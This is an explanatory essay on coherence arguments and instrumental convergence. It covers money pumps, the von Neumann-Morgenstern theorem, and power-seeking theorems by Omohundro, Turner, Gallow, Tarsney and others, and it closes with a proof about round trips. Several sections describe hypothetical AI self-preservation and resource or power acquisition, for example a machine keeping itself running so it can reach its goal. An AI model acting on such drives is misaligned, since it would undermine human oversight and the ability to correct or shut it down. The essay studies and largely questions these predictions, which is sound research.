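# Does pursuing instrumental goals make an agent act like a maximiser, and does it protect the agent from exploitation?

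## What is the argument, and what do its terms mean?

Coherence arguments belong to decision theory, the study of how agents choose and ought to choose. An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Roughly, the arguments are that an agent whose preferences do not fit together can lose things it values and get nothing back, so an agent that avoids such losses must have preferences that fit together and will choose as if it were maximising a single quantity. Economists and philosophers worked on these arguments for much of the twentieth century. Artificial intelligence researchers took them up in the late 2000s, hoping to make predictions about machines that had not yet been built.

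Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, gives an example in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). An agent prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Suppose it wants money only for what it can buy. A cook is about to hand over a slice of mushroom pizza, and the agent pays a penny to have pineapple instead. Before the slice arrives, the cook offers onion instead, for free, and the agent accepts. The cook then offers to replace the onion with mushroom, also for free, and the agent accepts. The agent ends up with the slice it was originally going to get, and is a penny poorer.

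Yudkowsky answers the possible objection that the penny has only changed hands by noting that it can stand for the time the agent wasted moving slices around. Nobody else gained that time, and the agent could have used it to get something it wanted. The example does not settle which topping the agent should like best. Three toppings can be strictly ranked in six ways, and an agent with any of these rankings would never pay to end up where it began.

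### Goals, preferences and utilities

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal, or subgoal, is something it wants because it helps to achieve a final goal. For the agent in the example, pizza is a final goal and the penny is an instrumental one. For a miser it might be the reverse, because whether a goal is final or instrumental depends on the agent. Humans tend to want survival for its own sake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that an artificial agent might not value survival for its own sake but might still try to survive, because it can do more to achieve its goals if it survives.

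A resource is a means that serves many goals and that an agent can count, add up and spend. Money and energy are resources, but the key to one door serves too few goals to be one, and a friend's goodwill is too hard to count. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Steve Omohundro (2007) reduces the basic resources to four: space, time, matter and free energy (energy in a form that can do useful work).

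In this literature, an agent prefers A to B if it is disposed to choose A when A and B are the only options. It is indifferent between them if it ranks them as equally good. A utility is a number assigned to an outcome so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. Older economists used the word to mean pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern reversed the order of explanation in 1944 by taking preference as basic and constructing the utility function to reflect it. On their usage, it makes no sense to explain a choice by its high utility, because the utility is a record of the choice.

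When an act could turn out in several ways, its expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(X) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

An as-if maximiser is an agent whose choices can be described as maximising a utility function, whatever happens inside it. For example, a cyclist rounding a bend leans as if solving an equation in speed and radius, but need not think of the equation. This debate concerns maximising in this weaker, as-if sense.

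A strategy is dominated if an available alternative is at least as good in every respect and better in some. The pizza buyer followed a dominated strategy, because it could have had the same mushroom slice and kept the penny. We can see that this was a mistake without knowing how the agent weighs pizza against pennies. The notion therefore appeals to people who want to criticise an agent's choices without criticising its tastes.

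A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with a sure loss because of how its preferences are structured. Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* adds the condition that the agent must know the whole set-up in advance, since losing to somebody who knows more than you isn't necessarily a sign of irrationality. Similarly, a Dutch book is a set of bets that are each acceptable to the agent but together lose it money whatever happens. Suppose an agent gives a coin a 60 per cent chance of landing heads and a 70 per cent chance of landing tails. It will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the coin lands heads, and 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it lands tails. If it buys both, it spends $1.30 and gets back one dollar, losing 30 cents however the coin lands.

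### Four axioms and a theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is the main reason people connect consistent preferences with maximising. In its usual modern form, the theorem rests on four axioms about an agent's preferences between prospects. A prospect is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a sure thing is a prospect with one outcome.

- Completeness: of any two prospects, the agent prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them. It never leaves a pair unranked.
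- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B by the agent's lights, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. The pizza preferences break this axiom.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that yields A with some probability, and otherwise C, to a gamble that yields B with the same probability, and otherwise C. A coin toss that might cancel the choice altogether should not reverse it.
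- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then it would give up B for a gamble between A and C if A were likely enough, and would keep B if C were likely enough. No outcome is so bad that the agent would refuse every risk of it, however small.

The theorem is that if an agent's preferences satisfy all four conditions, there is a utility function u such that the agent finds X at least as good as Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y). The converse also holds. The function is unique except for its zero and its unit, so adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying every utility by the same positive number, leaves the preferences it represents unchanged.

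The pizzas can illustrate the construction. Once the agent has revised its preferences to rank onion first, pineapple second and mushroom last, we assign onion a utility of 1 and mushroom a utility of 0. The axioms guarantee that there is a gamble between onion and mushroom that the agent finds exactly as good as getting pineapple for certain. If that gamble gives a 60 per cent chance of onion, pineapple has a utility of 0.6.

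We can predict other choices from that one measurement. Suppose the agent is offered a choice between (i) an even chance of onion or pineapple and (ii) a 75 per cent chance of onion, otherwise mushroom. By independence, the agent can swap the pineapple in (i) for the gamble it finds equally good, which turns (i) into an 80 per cent chance of onion, otherwise mushroom. So the agent takes (i), which also has the higher expected utility, at 0.8 against 0.75 for (ii).

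Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not involve money, trade or loss, and it contains no reason to obey its axioms. The philosopher Elliott Thornley emphasised this in *There are no coherence theorems* (February 2023). He wrote that neither this theorem nor its best-known relatives state that an agent which fails to maximise expected utility will pursue dominated strategies. Showing that an agent which breaks an axiom will lose something takes a further argument for each axiom. Gustafsson sets out to supply those arguments. He judges that he has compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something that is almost a money pump for continuity.

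### The argument in four steps

The argument about resources takes a different route to a more limited conclusion.

1. Most final goals make certain resources useful.
2. A capable agent does not knowingly give up a useful resource for nothing.
3. An agent that never does so trades at consistent rates.
4. Such an agent therefore acts as if maximising, as measured in that resource, and nobody can lead it into a sure loss of it.

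The first step is a generalisation with exceptions, such as a hermit's goal of owning nothing. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) supports it by arguing that most goals take physical and computational resources, and that more resources usually allow better outcomes. Even a robot built to win chess games needs electricity and time to compute. The posting then derives resource-related subgoals for a system that maximises expected utility. Using that derivation for step 1 would be circular, because step 4 concludes that the agent acts as if it were a maximiser. Step 1 needs only an agent that can work out what its goal requires and will make the effort to get it.

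The second step depends mostly on the words "nothing" and "knowingly". Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, counts a system as exploited only if it "loses resources with no compensating benefit, according to its own values". By this definition, a donor who values helping a hospital and a tourist who burns petrol on a scenic loop to enjoy the view have not given up resources for nothing. "Knowingly" limits the step to losses the agent is aware of, so the step does not rule out an agent losing money on a painting it doesn't know is forged.

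Step 3 moves from single trades to rates of exchange. Suppose an agent will sell an hour of its computing time for 10 cents and buy the same hour back for 12. It loses two cents each time someone takes it through this loop of trades. Loops can also involve several goods. If an hour trades for 10 cents and a gram of copper for 5, then an hour has to trade for two grams to rule out a loss. If the agent trades an hour for only one gram, it can sell the gram for 5 cents and buy back the hour for 10, which leaves it with the same hour and 5 cents less. Some algebra extends this to any number of goods and shows that if the agent never accepts a losing loop, its rates are consistent with one another. The rates can still vary with time and quantity. Almost everyone values a second umbrella less than the first, and that doesn't create a losing loop.

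Once the rates agree, one can price everything the agent trades in a single resource and add it up. Write m for the money it holds, x₁, x₂ and so on for the quantities of its other goods, and r₁, r₂ and so on for the rates at which it trades them for money:

V = m + r₁x₁ + r₂x₂ + …

If the agent is offered a choice between three hours and two grams (40 cents at the rates above) and one hour and seven grams (45 cents), it takes the second bundle. It behaves as if it were maximising V, even if it has never computed V. The second half of step 4 follows because each trade the agent accepts leaves V no lower than before. A series of trades that returns all its goods therefore cannot leave it with less money than it started with.

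The restriction "as measured in that resource" matters because an agent may be exploitable relative to one resource but not another. An agent is exploitable relative to a resource if it is open to a series of trades or bets that is certain to lose it some of that resource and give it nothing it wants in return. For example, if the pizza buyer has the same circular tastes but a firm rule against paying for swaps, it will never lose money this way, but it may lose a whole afternoon to free swaps.

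### The more ambitious claim

Much of the literature argues for a broader conclusion than the four steps above, which cover only the agent's dealings in money or energy. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley summarises the usual argument: (1) theorems show that an agent which cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies; (2) sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies; so (3) these agents will be representable as maximising expected utility. This argument does not involve any particular resource, and its conclusion covers everything the agent cares about, including its final goals and every gamble over them.

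The pizza buyer with its rule against paying avoids exploitation even though no utility function fits its tastes. Such a function would have to give onion a higher number than pineapple, pineapple a higher number than mushroom, and mushroom a higher number than onion. If the free swaps also take no time, the agent loses nothing measurable, and the four steps give no ground for complaint. To close this gap, Gustafsson adds a requirement of rationality that if you really prefer X to Y, you must also prefer some slightly worse version of X to Y. An agent that meets this requirement will pay something for a swap, and can then be exploited by the money pump. The requirement is plausible, but it is an extra premise about what preferring is, and an agent could have every reason to guard its money without satisfying it.

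The narrower claim also makes it harder to excuse behaviour that looks wasteful. Someone who travels in a circle between three cities can say that they wanted to travel. If travelling is a final goal for them, that may well be true, and then nothing was wasted. An agent that wants money only as a means cannot use this excuse when it ends up with less money and nothing else to show for it. However, the narrower conclusion is less informative, because it describes how an agent will handle its budget but reveals very little about what the agent will spend it on.

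### Where the argument came from

Omohundro, an AI researcher with a company called Self-Aware Systems, presented the argument at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco in September 2007. He set it out more fully in a paper, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), and more directly in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which appeared in a conference volume in February 2008. In the talk, he explained that von Neumann and his successors had started from a list of axioms that a rational person was supposed to accept. Omohundro thought it hard to argue that a machine that had developed in some complicated way would obey any particular list. He said there was a much stronger argument that a machine that broke the axioms would lose resources as a result. So he recast the theory in terms of "vulnerabilities", each of which "burns up your resources with no benefit from your perspective".

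The losses in his argument are therefore losses of resources, as in the four steps. He drew the ambitious conclusion, telling the San Francisco audience that a system with none of these vulnerabilities must behave as a rational economic agent, with a utility function for its preferences and a separate set of probabilities for its beliefs. From this he derived four "drives" that such a system would have: towards efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition and creativity.

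Bostrom credited Omohundro's papers as pioneering and gave the idea about common means its present name, the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis holds that some instrumental goals would help agents achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. People have good instrumental reasons to file their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do so. Bostrom did not build on the coherence half of Omohundro's case, and in one passage he doubted it.

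Yudkowsky took up that half. His essays made "dominated strategy" the standard phrase and spread the idea among people who work on AI safety. The fullest introduction is the essay that uses pizzas as an example. He also borrowed Omohundro's example of an agent that wastes a lot of time on taxi rides because it has circular preferences among three Californian cities. In a note to *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, he describes his demonstrations as intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, and grants that no mathematician would call them proofs.

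### Where the objections land

J. Dmitri Gallow questions step 1 in his draft *Instrumental Convergence?*, where he uses decision theory to study what an agent with randomly selected desires would do. He does not find that most of the means on Bostrom's list are as widely convergent as the thesis requires.

Bostrom himself raises a doubt about step 2. An agent that does not expect to meet a clever bookmaker, or that refuses to bet, has little to lose from some incoherence in its beliefs, and it saves the effort of removing it. The philosopher Adam Bales adds in *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, which Riley Harris has summarised, that guarding against every possible series of trades takes more computation than any real system could perform.

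Step 3 attracts the most attention. Some critics hold that rates may properly change with the time or the circumstances. *Consistencies as meta preferences* describes the Californian traveller as someone who lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and likes weekends in San Jose, so it makes perfect sense for them to keep going round. Others point to foresight, which means taking one's predicted later choices into account when choosing now. An agent that foresees the whole series of trades can refuse an early one, and so keep both its money and its circular preferences. Others defend incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked without treating them as equally good. An agent with incomplete preferences may have no rate of exchange between two goods, and it is not obvious that it must lose anything as a result.

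The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objects to the first half of step 4 on the grounds that "acts as if maximising" may exclude no behaviour. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that whatever an agent does, some utility function ranks that exact history above every other. Katja Grace restates the objection in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* before replying to it. She explains that it matters for AI risk because plenty of possible behaviour is harmless, so a property that all behaviour shares cannot be evidence of danger.

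Bales also objects to how people read the second half of step 4. Safety from a sure loss is a technical property of an agent's pattern of preferences. An agent can have it and still lose its savings to someone who knows more about the stock market.

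## Why would agents with different goals want the same resources?

Omohundro and Bostrom supported step 1 of the argument, that most final goals make certain resources useful, with examples. A machine that wants paperclips predicts that there will be fewer of them if it is destroyed, so it has a reason to keep itself running. A machine that wants proofs or clean rivers has the same reason. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent out for coffee, which can't fetch the coffee if it stops working. A project with no natural end can also always use more resources. Bostrom imagines a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of π. There is always another digit to calculate, so the machine always has a use for another computer.

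Cases like these make the claim plausible, but they cannot show that it holds for most goals, because they only cover goals that people find easy to imagine. Several researchers have therefore tried to prove something more general.

### A theorem about regions nobody cares about

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models a universe divided into regions. At each step, an agent allocates resources among the regions, which determines the actions it can take in each. Some actions use up resources and others produce new ones. The agent assigns a utility to the final state of each region and follows the feasible strategy that gives the highest sum.

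An agent may be indifferent to a region, meaning that its utility is the same whatever happens there. The region may still offer a "cheap lunch", a course of action that may need some resources to start but returns them and yields more. Solar panels are an example, because making them takes energy that they later return. If the agent can fit the cheap lunch in alongside an optimal strategy, at least one optimal strategy harvests the region, though another may leave it alone.

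Benson-Tilsen and Soares add an assumption to show that every optimal strategy harvests the region. Let u be the best total the agent can reach in the other regions without outside resources. They assume that the harvested resources would make possible a strategy in those regions worth strictly more than u. An agent that left the region alone would then get less than it could.

Another theorem covers an agent that cares a little about the region. If Δ is the largest difference the region's state could make to the agent's utility, every optimal strategy still harvests the region when the better strategy elsewhere is worth more than u + Δ. For example, if u is 10, the better strategy is worth 13 and Δ is 2, the agent harvests. If Δ is 4 instead, the theorem does not determine whether it harvests.

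They illustrate this with a toy universe in which each region is a row of bits. The agent wants 1s, and it can burn a bit in one region to get the energy to turn a 0 into a 1 in another. If the agent is indifferent to one region, and the other regions together start with at least as many 0s as that region has bits, then every optimal strategy burns all of that region's bits, or all but one.

The proof relies mainly on the assumption that extra resources make a strictly better strategy available. Given this assumption, the proof takes a few lines, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect their theorems to seem trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's case obvious. However, step 1 is a claim about most goals, and the theorems don't show how many goals satisfy the assumption.

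### Counting the goals

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), the AI researcher Alexander Turner and his colleagues tried to count how many goals favour the same action. For example, an agent might have two buttons. The left leads to outcome A, and the right leads to a further choice among B, C and D. We know nothing about what the agent wants, so we assign utilities to the four outcomes at random, without favouring any of them. Leaving ties aside, each outcome has a one in four chance of being the best, so an agent that goes for its best outcome will press the right button three times in four.

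We can make the same point without probabilities. If an assignment gives A the highest number, such as 10 for A, 5 for B, 3 for C and 0 for D, then swapping A's number with that of B, C or D gives that outcome the highest number instead. Each assignment that favours the left button therefore has three relabelled versions that favour the right one. Turner and colleagues apply this kind of swapping to reward functions, which assign a number to each state of an environment. They show that, in environments with suitable symmetries, keeping more options open is optimal for most relabelled versions of any reward function.

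Staying alive is like pressing the right button, because a dead agent has only one possible future. Keeping money is like it too, because an agent with ten dollars can choose any one of several things to buy until it spends the money.

The count depends on what we assign utilities to. In a common formal treatment, an agent produces an action and receives an observation at every step, whatever has happened before. Suppose that after pressing the left button, an agent presses one of three further buttons, none of which does anything. If only outcomes have utility, the extra presses don't matter and A still counts once. But if we assign utility to whole sequences of actions and observations, then "left, then first button", "left, then second button" and "left, then third button" are three different things an agent might want. Each of the original buttons now leads to three sequences, so the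 best sequence starts with the right button only half the time. In longer cases too, every first action leaves the agent the same number of possible sequences, so no first action has an advantage.

The convergence result therefore applies to goals about how things turn out, but not to everything a utility function can represent. Utility functions can represent so much that any behaviour counts as maximising one.

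### Does step 1 assume the conclusion?

Using these theorems to establish step 1 would be circular, because they assume the agent already maximises. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define their agent as one that takes the best feasible strategy, and Turner's theorem describes optimal behaviour.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also assumes an expected utility maximiser. He mentions the coherence argument as one possible justification but says he is sceptical of it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares grant that no real system can literally maximise expected utility in a realistic environment, and that we cannot learn from their model when an agent with limited computing power would start to behave like the one they model.

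Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the assumption that the agent optimises. They consider any procedure that takes a setting, such as a utility function or a number, and returns a probability for each outcome. In their example, the video game character Pac-Man can die to a ghost at once, or survive and get a cherry or an apple. A procedure is retargetable from death to fruit if, whenever a setting makes death more likely than fruit, rearranging that setting can make fruit more likely. Turner and Tadepalli prove that if each setting favouring death has n such rearrangements, and no two settings share one, then at least n settings favour fruit for every one that favours death.

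A maximiser meets the condition, but so do a procedure that picks one of the three endings at random and a procedure that reads a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1. A procedure that chooses death on every setting does not meet it.

This shows that the tendency to keep options open does not depend on maximising. It doesn't establish step 2, though, because avoiding waste requires an agent that chooses options for what they lead to. The random procedure has no goal that survival would serve. It survives two times in three only because two of the three endings involve surviving. If we offered it the same ending with or without an extra penny, it would leave the penny half the time.

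It would be enough for the argument to assume that the agent plans towards some outcomes and that more of the resource never makes those outcomes harder to reach. Planning towards an outcome means choosing acts because one expects them to help bring it about. A planner need not be able to compare every pair of outcomes, weigh risks consistently or get the most out of what it has. For example, a traveller might want to visit Rome and to see the sea, but be unable to say which matters more. Having more money makes neither harder to do, so the traveller has nothing to gain by getting rid of it. To have a positive reason to keep the money, the traveller must also find that it sometimes makes one of these outcomes easier to reach. This is close to what Benson-Tilsen and Soares assumed for their stronger theorem, but it doesn't require the traveller to maximise anything.

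### Useful to have, or worth pursuing?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow separates the claim that resources would be valuable for an agent to have from the claim that it would be rational for the agent to pursue them. Bostrom's statement of the thesis joins the two with the word "implying". Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth.

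In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) draws the same distinction and adds that agents have many goals at once. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. A state can seek power without destroying its competitors, since it may give some weight to the people who live in them.

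These are good objections to the prediction that AI systems will seize power over humanity, which Gallow and Thorstad are arguing against. They are much weaker against the argument about resources, which only assumes that an agent won't throw away the money it has, not that it will try to get more. For example, someone who would never give up their evenings to get rich still wouldn't burn banknotes.

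Gallow also tests the second claim formally, using an imaginary superintelligence called Sia whose desires we draw at random. Sia can care about any detail of how the world goes, including which acts she performs. For any two acts in a one-off decision, she is equally likely to prefer either one. But in a series of decisions, something like the one-against-three result returns. In a game he calls Take or Wait, Sia can take each day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next day's. If there are ten prizes and she must take one, she has ten possible plans, only one of which is to take the first prize. If each plan is equally likely to be her favourite, she waits on the first day nine times in ten. Letting her care about her own acts doesn't even out the count, because taking a prize ends the game and leaves no further acts to care about.

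Gallow accepts that random desires produce a bias towards choices that allow more choices later, but he denies that this is a bias towards survival or wealth. Suppose Sia, whose desires are random, can either stop, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. More plans begin with playing than with stopping, so, other things being equal, she is much more likely to play. Counting plans alone can therefore favour an act that risks the agent's life.

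He also finds biases towards acts that leave less to chance and towards keeping one's present desires, but none towards acquiring resources. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute the bias towards keeping one's desires, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

### How much can we predict without knowing the goal?

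Tarsney thinks the convergence thesis is still partly right. He describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends the second's set in every direction, every agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will choose it. Tarsney suggests that extra money, energy or computing power might extend the set like this, though he admits that saying so takes a good deal of idealisation. Survival roughly fits the first case, because a dead agent can bring about only one lottery, and a living agent could get much the same one by doing nothing.

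Gallow objects to definitions of this kind. If power means being able to pursue your ends without giving anything up, then it is good to have, but free birthday candles are good to have too. Tarsney replies that his results also bear on what agents will give up for power. An agent that would gain in every direction will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get the better position.

Tarsney also proves that this kind of prediction has a limit. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent can choose between two positions. In the first, it can rule out one outcome of its choice, leaving an equal chance of each of the other three. In the second, it can raise the chance of one outcome of its choice to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that is easy to please, with utility 0 for one outcome and 1 for the others, gets an expected utility of 1 from the first position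 and 5/6 from the second. An agent that is hard to please, with utility 1 for one outcome and 0 for the others, gets 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. So we can't say which position an agent is more likely to choose without knowing something about its goals. Tarsney concludes that no ranking by power can cover every pair of positions and still predict what agents will choose.

He thinks convergence is more informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is attractive to an agent with almost any goal. It is much less informative about agents with many rivals, for whom seeking power is risky and rules out other good things, such as a quiet life.

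Step 2 relies on an easier comparison than the ones that cause this trouble. It compares an agent's position with the same position minus a penny. If the agent can ignore the penny, every lottery available to it without the penny is also available when it has the penny. The difficult comparisons matter more when an agent has to trade one resource for another.

### Goals that resources do not serve

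Some goals are soon satisfied. Gallow imagines that Sia's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources would only delay the milk. She needs money to buy it, but once she has delivered it, the change is of no use to her. More money wouldn't make her goal harder to reach, but it would no longer make it easier. Step 2 therefore doesn't apply to her, because she could drop the change in the street without acting against anything she wants.

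The economist Herbert Simon suggested in 1956 that agents might "satisfice", or carry out any plan that is good enough. A satisficer may have little use for surplus resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares warn that this doesn't guarantee modest behaviour, because building a powerful agent to do the job would also be good enough.

Other goals conflict with acquiring the resource or with surviving. If Sia wants only to end her own existence, and can do so immediately, she has no reason to preserve herself. An agent might also dislike power for its own sake. Tarsney accepts that this possibility means we can't be certain that any agent will choose more power. But if we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, he thinks it natural to suppose that an aversion to power is no more likely than an attraction to it, so agents may still tend, on balance, to choose more power.

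Having more of a resource can also make an ordinary goal harder to achieve. Gallow points out that a larger menu takes longer to choose from, and that having more options than other people can cause resentment. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, extra resources never hurt the agent because it can leave them unallocated without penalty. But a lottery winner whose relatives keep asking for loans has to deal with those requests even if she leaves the money unspent.

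Nobody has shown how common such goals are among the agents that exist or that people will build. Random assignment represents our ignorance of an agent's goals, and Tarsney says he has given no reason to think real AI systems will get their goals this way. When we know what an agent is for, we can check the weaker premise directly. A program that trades shares for a pension fund has a use for more money for as long as it runs, but the milk robot has a use for it only until it has paid for the milk.

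## Does wanting a resource as a means force consistent trade-offs?

Step 3 of the argument is that an agent that never gives up a resource for nothing trades at consistent rates. This is most persuasive for an agent that cares about the resource only for what it can buy. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky describes a hospital administrator called Robert, who has $100 million to spend and wants only to save as many lives as possible. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and will save three people. A liver transplant for a five-year-old costs $1 million and will save one. Teaching nurses to insert central lines hygienically costs $10,000 and will save a hundred people on average.

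Yudkowsky took Robert from the 2000 paper *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*. Most people in the experiment got angry with Robert for even considering whether the transplant was worth the money. But if Robert saves as many people as he can, he will act as if a life had a price, even though many of us feel that it has none.

Suppose that the last life he saves in the heart ward costs $200,000 and the last life he saves in the cancer ward costs $800,000. If he moves $800,000 from the cancer ward to the heart ward, he loses one patient and saves four others, provided the heart ward can keep saving people at the same cost. As he moves more money, he runs out of cheap ways to save people in the heart ward, and he cuts the most expensive treatments in the cancer ward first. The two costs therefore converge, and he keeps gaining lives until they meet at, say, $500,000. He then pays for every treatment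 that saves a life for less than $500,000 and turns down those that cost more.

Economists call this figure a shadow price. It reflects what the money could have done elsewhere, so Robert doesn't need to value money for its own sake. He doesn't need to have the figure in mind either. Yudkowsky suggests that Robert might find it taboo to name a price and keep adjusting the budget until he can't see how to save more lives. If he accepts every option below $500,000 per life, rejects every option above $600,000, and has none in between, any price in that range describes his choices equally well.

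The result requires options that are small compared with the budget. Yudkowsky gives the example of an option that saves 100,000 people for $200 million, which is only $2,000 per life but more than Robert can afford. The result can also fail with large options he can afford. Suppose he has $10 million left and can (i) save seven people for $6 million, (ii) save five people for $5 million, or (iii) save another five people for $5 million. His best plan is to take (ii) and (iii), which saves ten people at $1 million each, and turn down (i), which costs about $860,000 per life. No single price per life fits these choices, even though no other plan saves more people. If every option used only a tiny part of the budget, he could follow a single price and have almost no money left over.

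### When there is no single thing to count

Robert's goal is to save lives, but we can't identify waste by counting lives saved if he thinks some are more important to save than others. He might think, for example, that saving one ten-year-old is as important as saving five seventy-year-olds. He would then be right, by his own lights, to move $100,000 from a programme that saves eight seventy-year-olds to one that saves two ten-year-olds, even though this saves six fewer lives.

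Yudkowsky replaces the patients with fruit to show that we can still identify some waste. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then trades one orange for 2 apples and another for 3 apples. She ends up with 1 orange and only 5 apples. She lost 3 apples because she gave 4 for each orange, then got back 2 for one orange and 3 for the other. We only have to know that she prefers more apples to fewer to see that she made a mistake.

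People often value an orange less when they have several oranges and no apples, but this can't explain Alice's trades. If she preferred what she got to what she had at every trade, then she prefers 3 oranges to her original 8 apples and 1 orange, 2 apples and 2 oranges to 3 oranges, and 5 apples and 1 orange to 2 apples and 2 oranges. A consistent ranking would therefore have to put 5 apples and 1 orange above 8 apples and 1 orange.

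Yudkowsky claims that the same holds for any number of kinds of fruit. If no relative values would explain somebody's trades, then they could have rearranged the trades to get more of some kinds and no less of any other. He doesn't prove this, but there is a short proof of a related result about swaps on which an agent spends a single resource.

### The round-trip theorem

Suppose a delivery firm owns one vehicle at a time, and can pay money to swap it for another. More generally, an agent has one of finitely many options. Write w(x, y) for the most it will pay to swap x for y. If w(x, y) is negative, the agent demands money to make the swap. A round trip is a series of swaps that ends with the option the agent started with. The theorem is:

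No round trip has a positive total payment if and only if some function u assigns a number to each option such that w(x, y) ≤ u(y) − u(x) for every pair of options.

A round trip with a positive total is a money pump, because the agent gets back what it started with and has less money. The inequality means the agent never pays more for a swap than the resulting increase in u.

It is easy to prove that if there is such a function, there is no pump. Take a round trip from x to y to z and back to x. By the inequality, the total payment is at most

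[u(y) − u(x)] + [u(z) − u(y)] + [u(x) − u(z)] = 0.

Everything cancels, because the trip enters and leaves each option equally often. The same happens on a round trip of any length.

To prove the converse, suppose that no round trip has a positive total. Choose any option s as a starting point. For each option x, let u(x) be the highest total payment along any chain of swaps from s to x. A highest total exists because we only need to consider chains that don't repeat an option, and there are finitely many of these. Any chain that repeats an option contains a round trip, and cutting it out can't lower the chain's total, because the round trip's total is zero or negative.

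The chain from s to x with the highest total has a total of u(x). Adding a swap from x to y gives a chain from s to y with a total of u(x) + w(x, y). No chain to y has a higher total than u(y), so u(y) ≥ u(x) + w(x, y). Subtracting u(x) from both sides gives the inequality we wanted.

For example, the firm's limits might be as follows, in thousands of dollars:

| Swap | for a bicycle | for a van | for a truck |
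|---|---|---|---|
| A bicycle | – | 5 | 7 |
| A van | −6 | – | 4 |
| A truck | −10 | −5 | – |

We start from the bicycle, which gets a value of 0. The firm will pay 5 to go straight from the bicycle to the van, but only 7 − 5 = 2 in total to go by way of the truck, so the van gets a value of 5. The firm will pay 7 to go straight to the truck, but 5 + 4 = 9 to go by way of the van, so the truck gets a value of 9. With these values, all six limits in the table satisfy the inequality. Now suppose the firm would accept 8 instead of 10 to go from the truck back to the bicycle. A dealer could then take the firm from bicycle to van to truck to bicycle, and the firm would lose 5 + 4 − 8 = 1, or $1,000, on every round trip.

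R. T. Rockafellar introduced the condition on round trips in 1966 while studying convex functions (De Pascale, Kausamo and Wyczesany, *60 years of cyclic monotonicity*, 2023). *Remarks on the Afriat's theorem and the Monge-Kantorovich problem* (2013) compares it to the fact that a network has a shortest route between every two points exactly when no loop has a negative length. If we count each payment as a negative distance, the chain with the highest total payment is the shortest route. A function like u works like altitude. Whichever way you walk from a village to a summit, your total climb minus your total descent is the same, and it is zero if you return to the village.

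De Pascale and colleagues also describe a version for infinitely many options, in which the agent may refuse some swaps at any price. This version requires a limit on the total payment along chains of swaps between any two options, because the condition on round trips is no longer enough. Suppose our firm would pay n dollars to swap its bicycle for the nth in an endless list of vans, would swap any van for the truck for free, and would never swap back. It can't lose money on a round trip because it never makes one. But a dealer could charge it an arbitrarily large sum for the truck by choosing which van to offer first, so no function u could fit its behaviour. If the firm would reverse every swap for some finite sum, the round-trip condition is enough.

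### Never losing and never missing out

An agent that maximised u plus money would make every swap that cost less than the increase in u, so its limit w(x, y) would equal u(y) − u(x). The theorem guarantees only that w(x, y) is no higher than u(y) − u(x).

An agent that refuses every trade loses nothing, but it doesn't maximise anything of interest. If we represent its refusals by huge negative limits, we can satisfy the inequality by setting u to zero everywhere, or by making the truck worth $9,000 more than the bicycle, or $9,000 less. So we can't learn what the agent wants from the fact that some u fits its behaviour.

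We can rule out such agents by assuming that the most an agent will pay for a swap is also the least it will accept to reverse it, so that w(y, x) = −w(x, y). Applying the theorem in one direction gives w(x, y) ≤ u(y) − u(x), and applying it in the other gives w(x, y) ≥ u(y) − u(x), so w(x, y) = u(y) − u(x). *Remarks on the Afriat's theorem and the Monge-Kantorovich problem* uses similar reasoning for smooth paths, where travelling round a loop in both directions shows that the loop's total is exactly zero.

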